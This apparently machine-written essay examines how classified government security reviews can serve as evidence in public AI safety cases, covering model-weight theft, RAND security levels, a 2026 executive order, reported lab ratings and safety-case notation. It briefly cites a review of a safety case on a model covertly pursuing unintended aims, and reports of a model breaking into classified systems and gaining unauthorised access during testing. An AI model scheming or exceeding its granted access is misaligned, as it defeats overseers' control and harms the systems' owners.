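# Classified security assessments as evidence in public AI safety cases

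## Safety cases, model weights and secret government findings

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades for reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft. Since 2024, some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have written them too, and a few are public. A developer may claim in its safety case that nobody can steal the model, and may name the thieves it has in mind, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Few organisations can judge a claim about foreign intelligence services as well as a government security agency can. But if the agency classifies its findings, the developer cannot publish them. Readers of the public case then learn that a review took place, and perhaps what the reviewers concluded,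 and must decide how much weight to give the review.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case is what the developer holds to be true of the system. The evidence consists of test results, inspections, analyses and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone and the claim that it can safely fly in current wind conditions. A wind reading taken on the ground supports that claim only if the air there resembles the air the drone will fly through. Unexpected turbulence higher up would break the argument even though the reading is correct. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning any fact, condition or gap that weakens or invalidates a claim in the case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that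 AI safety cases sometimes skip the argument. In one framework they examined, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Safety cases originated in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. Other industries took them up after accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) links the rules for chemical plants to the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, and the rules for offshore oil to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The Piper Alpha inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part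 of buying equipment. Whoever runs the hazard remains responsible for the safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation repeated in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that the organisation responsible for a site writes and owns its case. The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### Why outsiders should be able to read the case

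Sujan and colleagues note that most safety cases in older industries are confidential. Independent assessors and a regulator read them for the public. When an AI safety case is published, anyone can try to do the assessor's main job of looking for defeaters.

The people who build a safety case are badly placed to search for its defeaters themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, and want the search to be a systematic and documented part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its team has either dismissed each potential defeater or openly accepted it as residual doubt. Without that discipline, a safety case can become mere paperwork, and Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that poor safety cases contributed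 to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" attitude.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. It assumed that a model would need the stealth of a top human operator to do severe damage. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. The update did this damage because it went through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed. The reviewers could make this objection without inside information, using only the published premise and some knowledge of history.

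Google DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis or a model of the system, so the same reviewers could not examine these, if they existed, and had to construct substitutes. They accept that developers must withhold some evidence for security or commercial reasons. In such cases, they write, the developer should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

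### Model weights and their theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they encode what the model can do. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* as a common reference for developers and policymakers. It argues for concentrating on weights mostly because of cost. RAND cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model and has to pay only to run it. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

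Money is only part of the loss. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these controls travels with a copied file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that the holder of a stolen weight file can run it at once and retrain it for other purposes, without any research of their own. Nor can the developer get the file back. By 2024 RAND already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. (Where a developer has chosen to release the weights to everyone, there is nothing left to protect.)

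Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so a network that limits and monitors outgoing data has a fair chance of detecting their theft, whereas a clever training method can leak in a conversation. But RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, bribed employees, tampered equipment and armed break-in, and strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer may guard its main servers well and still lose the weights from a second copy left on a less secure machine. Such a copy is a typical defeater for a claim that the weights are secure.

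### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

Whether weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that a system at each level should stop. It describes each class by roughly how many people and how much time and money a single operation has.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | What a system at this level should do |
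|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stop them |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stop most of them |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Likely stop them |
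| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Likely stop most such operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion | Plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The classes of attacker are unevenly spaced. The fifth has ten times as many people as the fourth and a hundred times the budget. Its 1,000 people also have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, and they use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Only a handful of operations are of this class, whereas the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 fourth-class operations a year. The security levels are also defined in weaker terms as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" the attacks it is meant to stop, while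 an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them, so even a true SL5 claim falls well short of a guarantee.

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for reaching it. RAND says explicitly that the benchmarks are not a compliance standard. A level is defined by whether the attack fails, so a developer could complete the whole list and still not be secure against the attacker in question. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. An industry task force has since set out to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

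### What classification is, and who decides

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. In the United States, the basic rules are in Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama in 2009. The order sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure an official could reasonably expect to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority decide what to classify. Many documents, however, become classified because their authors draw on classified material and have to carry over its markings. A report on a private company's network can therefore be classified because of a few paragraphs of intelligence, even if the rest came from the company's own engineers.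 Britain's levels are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

To read a classified report, a person needs a security clearance. This is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust that person with information up to a given level. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires this particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. An independent expert on AI security may well have neither a clearance nor a need to know, and cannot apply for a clearance just out of curiosity.

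The most obvious reason for an agency to classify a review of a laboratory's defences is that the review may describe flaws nobody has fixed. A list of these flaws would be useful to a thief until they were fixed, which in some cases will take a long time. RAND suggested that the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take five years to put in place, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop.

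The review may also reveal what the agency knows about foreign attackers. If it reports that a laboratory could withstand a certain technique, attackers who use that technique learn that the agency knows about it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND included a small number of attack methods in its public list because several experts testified to real cases, although there was no public evidence of them. The open literature on weight security therefore already depends a little on testimony its readers cannot check.

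Detailed findings can also expose the agency's own methods. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND authors, proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military cyber units attack important AI systems much as a foreign state would. They would use break-ins, deception of staff and zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about), including techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. States reuse zero-days from one operation to the next, and each use risks exposing them. An agency that gives a full account of how its testers got in could therefore lose the technique. Even a report that every attack failed, which contains no flaw for a thief to exploit, reveals what the agency tried.

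The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot tell whether a report was withheld for one of these reasons or for a legitimate one.

### Other kinds of secret

Laboratories and agencies keep many secrets that are not classified, and whether a secret is classified determines who may release it. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The layout of a laboratory's network could be one, and the laboratory is free to show it to an auditor under contract or publish it. The laboratory is not free to do either with an agency's classified report, even if the report is about the laboratory's own building.

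American agencies now mostly label sensitive but unclassified information "controlled unclassified information". The label covers material that does not meet the test for classification but that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Reading it requires a lawful government purpose but no clearance. A government review of a laboratory could carry this label and, though unclassified, never be released to the public.

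Private security schemes borrow vocabulary from government ones, which can cause confusion. RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information, but meeting it does not make a laboratory's weights classified. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues goes further by adapting the American government's rules for secure facilities, replacing "classified information" with "SL5-protected information" and government clearance with an internal one. In a safety case, "cleared staff" may therefore mean people the company vetted itself.

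### Stronger claims, less publishable evidence

Secrecy causes only minor problems at SL1 and SL2, the lowest security levels. These levels concern attackers that ordinary companies face all the time, and the experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what stops them. A developer can hire commercial testers and publish most of their findings once it has fixed the flaws.

RAND's experts agreed less about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The public record cannot settle a dispute this wide because it contains only attacks that someone discovered and disclosed. RAND warns that estimates based on it will be too low. Commercial testing has a similar limit. If attackers in the fifth class are years ahead of public knowledge, a test that uses only public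 techniques does not reproduce their methods.

A developer claiming SL5 can still publish parts of its security design, such as an isolated network or a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building, and outsiders can look for defeaters in the design. But government agencies are best placed to find out whether the design would stop the attacker named in the claim, and they have strong reasons to hide the intelligence and techniques they would use. As the claimed level rises, the developer's case depends more on what a government knows, and the developer can publish less of that evidence.

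## What governments review in 2026 and what they make public

The United States government already runs secret reviews of frontier AI, but the ones it has announced cover models, not the defences around them. In a capability review, testers measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it. They need the running model and a set of tasks, and they produce a score. To review weight security, assessors have to find out whether an attacker could copy the model, which means examining servers, staff, suppliers and buildings, and ideally trying to break in.

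A test of how well a model can hack provides almost no evidence of how well its developer protects it from theft, and vice versa. A model that fails every hacking task could be stored on a well-guarded server or on an employee's unlocked laptop. The main connection is that thieves have more to gain from a more capable model, so a high score is a reason to demand strong protection, but not evidence that the protection exists. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "security" for both. If a developer writes that the government reviewed its latest model for security, it may mean only that officials measured how well the model can hack.

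### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section, on frontier models, requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Agencies must also set the threshold in this process at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

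The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security share the work. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the head of CISA and several White House officials. The text does not indicate what the threshold or the tasks are.

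The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to *other trusted partners*, which may be well before the public can use it. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the 30 days as coming before publication, and other outlets did much the same.

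Breaking Defense also thought that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the agency has to build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. That is true of the benchmark, but the duty to build it falls on the agencies. No clause obliges a developer to hand over a model, and the order explicitly rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. (The NSA could presumably run its tasks on any model that is already on sale, without asking anyone.)

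Under the order, officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn its model's score without being free to publish it, and the order gives developers no enforceable right to the score.

The order does not provide for any assessment of how a developer guards its weights. Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section provides for laboratory inspections. The early-access clause includes conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk, but these apply to the access the government receives and are meant to stop a model from leaking through the government. Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which might deter some thieves but does not test any defences.

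A developer whose model had been through the entire process could truthfully mention an NSA review in its safety case. The review would be evidence about the model's hacking ability, but a reader might mistake it for evidence about whether the model's weights could be stolen.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to finish the benchmark and the framework, which the Congressional Research Service calculated as August 1 in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In August, the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details, Semafor reported. Members of Congress were already calling the administration's approach to AI "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

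AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist explained the objection by comparing AI models with medicines and cars, which no government approves by secret methods. Outsiders can examine how a crash test works and judge whether it is a good one. If the whole procedure is secret, they cannot tell whether the government evaluates models well, so learning that a model passed gives them little reassurance.

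The same column also defended the White House on two grounds. First, it argued that there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe. It compared the field today to aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents and regulation made flying safe. Second, it argued that the framework mainly gives the government a head start. Private companies know more about AI than officials do, and knowing early what a new model can do is useful for cyber attack and defence. On this view, a government would want to keep such knowledge secret anyway.

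The first argument supports publication at least as well as secrecy, because if the framework is rudimentary, publishing it would give little away and outside researchers could help improve it. The second argument is a good reason to hide the tasks and the scores. If the NSA has learned that a certain model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, announcing it would help attackers and warn targets. But the argument is a weaker reason to hide which models officials test, who decides, and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the framework, so its text did not require the White House to keep the framework's details private.

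The public learned the basic scope of the programme anyway, from anonymous sources. Semafor noted that people familiar with the matter had told Politico that the vetting would cover only the top-tier products of American developers and would exempt cheaper AI software.

The head-start argument suggests that officials designed the process to inform themselves. If so, they had no particular reason to make the results useful as evidence for readers of a safety case.

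### What officials do beyond the order

The NSA seems to do more than the order describes. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, December 6), VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials keep it quiet.

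The article does not name the models or the people who described the scrutiny, so the details are hard to check. An Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*, gives some support to the general picture. It says that earlier in 2026 the administration invoked national security to block OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models, then relented once it was satisfied with assurances about the models' safety. Those blocks do not fit easily with the word "voluntary" in the order.

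VandeHei's main example concerns encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

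Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal this work and use it to break encryption, which gave them an unusually strong reason to care about the laboratories' security. VandeHei notes that the laboratories secure themselves. He reports that officials asked them to stop the research and urged everyone else to upgrade their encryption, but his article does not mention an inspection of the laboratories' defences. One may have taken place in secret, but outsiders could not use it as evidence.

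Secret findings sometimes reach the public by word of mouth. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him about tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos reportedly broke into almost all of the classified systems it was tried against, within hours. IBTimes UK noted in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* that no government agency had publicly confirmed this. Warner is well placed to hear such things and the claim could well be true, but it is his summary of Rudd's summary. To assess it, a reader needs to know which systems the testers chose, what access they gave the model at the start and what they counted as a break-in. Even with those details, the finding would concern what Mythos can do to other people's computers and would have no bearing on how well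 Anthropic protects Mythos.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own capability reviews, which developers can decline. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. A safety case may therefore lack a government finding either because the finding is secret or because no review took place.

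### The ratings reported in December 2026

The most widely repeated public information about weight security is a *Financial Times* report from December 4, 2026, which said that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. Protothema, a Greek news site that summarised the story, attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report.

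Reuters wrote that the laboratories "are currently classified at or just below security level 3". Here "classified" means that somebody rated the laboratories at that level, not that the ratings are classified information.

A laboratory slightly below SL3 may not stop even a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and one at SL3 should not expect to stop a capable state. For example, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance. This does not mean that a theft has happened, and the Israeli news site Ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, pointed out that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

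Anthropic said that RAND had prepared the assessments without access to its systems, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's report *„NYT": Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*. Ynet had described them as new assessments carried out at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the assessors had inside access. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had answered a request for comment when RMF24 reported this, so the report's attribution to RAND relies on Anthropic's statement. If the attribution is correct, the best-known ratings of laboratories' weight security came from RAND rather than a government, and at least Anthropic's rating was made without an inspection.

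By then RAND had a suitable standard for judging a company's security. In August it had published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a set of 262 security controls adapted from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a company could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months. RAND began the work on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts. An outsider could check the measures a company has announced against such a list, but could not see many of the controls in place. An assessor without access may therefore give a company too little credit for defences it keeps quiet about, or too much for ones that exist only in a policy document.

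Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security practices. She told the *Financial Times* on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China. Getting there would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, also told the newspaper on the record that the laboratories could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

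By June 2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already described the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. Several people using the same scale have thus reached about the same answer. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they had separate information. If they all relied on the same announcements, reported breaches and conversations with the same few insiders, their answers amount to little more than one estimate.

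Rosen also argued that the companies need more from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. If so, the companies are defending themselves against state attackers, and assessing those defences, without some of what the government knows about the attackers.

### What the developers say about their own protection

The ratings look more credible given what Anthropic had already published. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. The second admission places Anthropic below SL4. The first may place it slightly below SL3, since RAND's third class of attacker includes an employee with sensitive access, although a "sophisticated" insider could be a harder case than RAND had in mind. Anthropic's complaint that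 RAND had no access is a fair criticism of the method, but it does little to undermine the conclusion, because Anthropic does have access and had said much the same.

A company gains little by admitting weakness, so such an admission is also easier to believe than a claim of strength. In the same report, Anthropic said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. That statement deserves less weight, because Anthropic presumably had to judge its competitors from outside, as RAND had to judge Anthropic.

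In the risk report it published in February 2026, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to help anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. The report's chapter on these weapons lists seven protections, including model weight security, real-time filters and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The protections apply to models under ASL-3, a tier in Anthropic's own safety policy that is different from RAND's SL3. The filters work only while the model stays on the company's servers, so they and much of the rest of the list depend on the weights being secure.

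On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would put off training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

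These statements are specific and most describe real costs, so they are better evidence than a general assurance. But a reader cannot infer a security level from them. The figure of 18,000 shows that the company looked hard and that there was a lot to find, but a security level depends on whether an attack fails, and a state needs only one flaw that the company missed. The restricted clusters could matter more. If the assessments behind the newspaper report predate the clusters, the ratings may already be somewhat out of date.

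OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times* was much vaguer. According to Protothema, the company called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. It named no attacker and no security level. An outsider looking for a defeater would have nothing to test, because almost any state of OpenAI's defences would be compatible with the reply. Anthropic answered that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which government and industry have to cooperate. In these replies, neither company claimed to be at a higher level than the one reported.

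AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI developers' safety commitments, found that their published policies involved only SL3 or SL4 security, even for powerful AI, though the companies may have changed those policies since. The blog also warned that a company cannot start operating at SL5 on the day it needs to, which fits RAND's view that the strongest protections take years to build.

### Calls for outside inspection

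Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December that independent evaluators should have access to companies' internal systems to assess both what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. Amodei's proposal for legislation, as Mathur summarises it, goes further. Companies would have to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and some evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, which would let them see the defences they were judging.

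## What an undisclosed finding adds to a safety argument

Suppose a developer publishes a safety case claiming that one model's weights have SL4 protection, meaning that its defences would likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL4 protection would put this developer somewhat ahead of real ones, going by the ratings reported in December 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

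The claim is too broad to support in one step, so the developer splits it into five sub-claims, one for each main way an attacker could get in. They follow the five "streams" in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who call the hardware stream "machine security". For each sub-claim, the developer adopts measures from RAND's SL4 benchmark and offers some evidence that they work.

| Route the attacker cannot use | One measure from RAND's SL4 benchmark | The developer's evidence |
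|---|---|---|
| Network | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store | Classified government penetration test |
| Physical access | No unauthorised devices near the weight store | Published summary by commercial testers |
| Personnel | Occasional integrity tests of employees | Published vetting policy |
| Supply chain | Only approved applications can run | Published audit of the software inventory |
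| Hardware | Processors that shield the weights while a program uses them | Chip maker's security documentation |

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system using an attacker's methods. In the example, a government agency carried one out on the developer's network and classified the report. The safety case's only sentence about the test states that government testers found no path to the weights.

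Even at face value, the sentence bears on only one of the five rows. An attacker who bribes an administrator, for example, does not need a hole in the network. The five rows may also not cover every attack. RAND's list includes model distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers to many queries, and this does not clearly belong to any one row. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of "composition attacks", in which someone extracts data by combining individually authorised operations. The developer therefore also needs to show that the SL4 claim is true if all five sub-claims are true, and a secret network test cannot show that.

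### How the notation marks support held elsewhere

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. One common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In a GSN diagram, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, with arrows leading down to narrower goals and finally to evidence. Engineers can divide a large case into modules. When one module relies on a claim supported in another, it includes an "away goal", a rectangle that repeats the claim and names the other module.

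In the example, the developer's public case is one module and the agency's report is another. A reader who follows the arrows down to the network claim reaches an away goal and has to stop. In GSN, an author cannot break down an away goal in the module that cites it, because the supporting argument belongs in the module the goal came from.

The notation permits hiding that module, because SCSC allows an author to publish only an "interface", a selection of the module's goals. It gives protecting intellectual property as one reason for doing so. But the interface should include all the context that applies to each published goal, such as assumptions, definitions and operating limits. Anyone who cites the goal in a public case also asserts that this context is consistent with the context of their own case. SCSC gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week and a supporting argument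 that covers only Monday to Friday. The support is invalid, however good the weekday evidence is.

The hardware row could easily contain a mismatch like this. Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models for current AI chips exclude physical attacks. If the developer cites the chip maker's claims as evidence of protection against a spy who can open the server, it is relying on claims that don't cover that attack. An outsider can catch this mistake by reading the chip maker's documents. An outsider would need to know the context of the agency's finding to catch the same mistake in the network row, and the one published sentence leaves that context out.

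Software tools exchange safety cases using a common data model, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG, 2026). Each claim in SACM has a status label. OMG defines "assumed" to mean that the author deliberately offers no support, "needsSupport" to mean that the claim requires more support, and "asCited" to mean that it relies on a claim made elsewhere. An away goal in GSN becomes a citing claim in SACM, under the conversion rules in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*. A goal whose author promises support from another module, but has not yet specified the link, becomes "needsSupport", the same status as a goal that nobody has argued for. Readers could sensibly treat a vague mention of "a government review" as "needsSupport" too.

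A citation can also be empty. SACM has a flag to show that an element cites another and a field to identify the cited element. OMG requires the flag whenever the field is filled in, but it doesn't require a flagged element to fill in the field, so a file could apparently contain a claim marked as a citation that points to nothing. A pointer to a classified report is not much more useful to a reader without a clearance.

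Both GSN and SACM let an author give reasons to trust a citation. In GSN, the author can attach a separate "confidence argument" to a piece of evidence or to the link between evidence and claim. In SACM, one claim can be about another, for instance about how confident a reader should be in it. The developer in the example can therefore publish an argument for believing the agency's statement, even though it cannot publish the argument that its network is secure.

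### The five premises

To accept the network claim because of the secret test, an outsider has to accept five premises:

- **Scope:** the agency tested the systems, the weights and the kind of attack that the public claim is about.
- **Competence:** its team could have found a path that an SL4 attacker would find.
- **Candour:** the agency reported everything relevant that the team found.
- **Faithful relay:** the public sentence matches the classified report.
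- **Currency:** what the team found is still true.

These premises also have to hold for a commercial test with a published report, but readers of that report can check much of this for themselves.

A failure of scope is easy to miss because the public sentence can still be true. For example, the agency may have tested the office network when the weights were on a research cluster. RAND considers five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet and installations run by other organisations. A test of one may provide little evidence about the others. The phrase "level 4" is also ambiguous, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have separate scales for weights and for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for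 its algorithmic insights.

Critics can also object that the developer wants a good result and probably helped decide what the agency would test. The best answer is to publish the test's scope without its findings: which model and sites it covered, what access the testers started with, and what would have counted as success. The agency may reply that this would show thieves what nobody has checked. That is a good reason to withhold a list of individual servers, but a weak reason to withhold the number of data centres.

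Competence is harder to judge, because a weak team and a strong team can both report that they found nothing. Some of a spy agency's hackers may be the best in the world, but the agency could have sent junior staff, or network specialists who know little about AI chips. Skill at breaking into other people's systems also does not guarantee good judgement about defence. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The developer could publish the team's size and relevant experience. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies before. But a qualified team can still do a poor job, so evidence that the team had found a flaw someone else already knew about would be more convincing.

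The doubt about candour arises because intelligence agencies keep zero-days for use against foreign targets. If the testers reached the weights through one of these flaws, the agency would have to choose between warning the developer and keeping the flaw secret. It might then report only that it found no path caused by the developer's own mistakes, which would be true but which a reader could take to mean that it found no path at all. The agency could address this by declaring that its finding covers every technique the team tried, including those it will not describe, without revealing any of them. A dishonest agency could make the same declaration, but an official would then have to sign a false statement rather than a vague one.

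If the developer writes the public sentence, it is doubtful that the sentence will report the finding faithfully, because the developer benefits from favourable wording. Officials who know that the sentence is misleading may be unable to correct it without disclosing classified information. A useful rule in GSN is that an away goal must repeat the original claim word for word. To follow it, the agency would have to write and release the sentence itself, and the developer would quote it in full. If the government carried out three reviews, the developer could still cite only the one that went well, so it should also disclose how many government reviews took place.

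A finding can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers find new flaws and build new tools. RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time. A finding should therefore have an expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly asks for a justified period of validity for the safety case and an explanation of what observations would invalidate it.

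The agency's sentence supports the network claim only if all five premises are true. Scope, relay and currency are mostly matters of record, so the agency and the developer could largely settle them in public without revealing any flaws. Competence and candour depend on what happened inside the agency, so outsiders will usually have to rely more on trust for these two.

### Three claims of different strength

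The developer could report the same test in three ways:

1. A government review took place.
2. Government testers found no path to the weights within a stated effort.
3. The weights have SL4 protection.

A developer's statement that a government agency reviewed its security does not imply that the reviewers found no way to break in. They may have found several, or they may have read policy documents and never attempted a break-in. A developer that failed its review badly could truthfully make the same statement. At most, the statement is evidence that the developer was willing to let the agency look.

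The second claim is much more informative, but it does not imply the third. Testing is one item in RAND's SL4 benchmark, which also includes four independent layers of security and every measure from the three lower levels. RAND wants the testing to be ongoing, with automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. A team can make a lot of progress and still find "no path", for example if it gets through three of the four layers and then runs out of time. In RAND's own ratings, though, an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

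An agency's finding could also be right while its readers disagree about what SL4 requires, and a secret test does not resolve that disagreement. RAND's experts, for example, disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

The third claim also doesn't imply the second. An SL4 system should stop *most* standard operations, so a test team could reach the weights without strictly refuting the claim, and the developer could call the breach one of the exceptions. The definition allows this excuse, though outsiders should be wary of it. A single test is therefore a poor way to settle an SL4 claim in either direction. Even defences that stop nine operations out of ten have about a 65 percent chance of being breached at least once in ten independent attempts.

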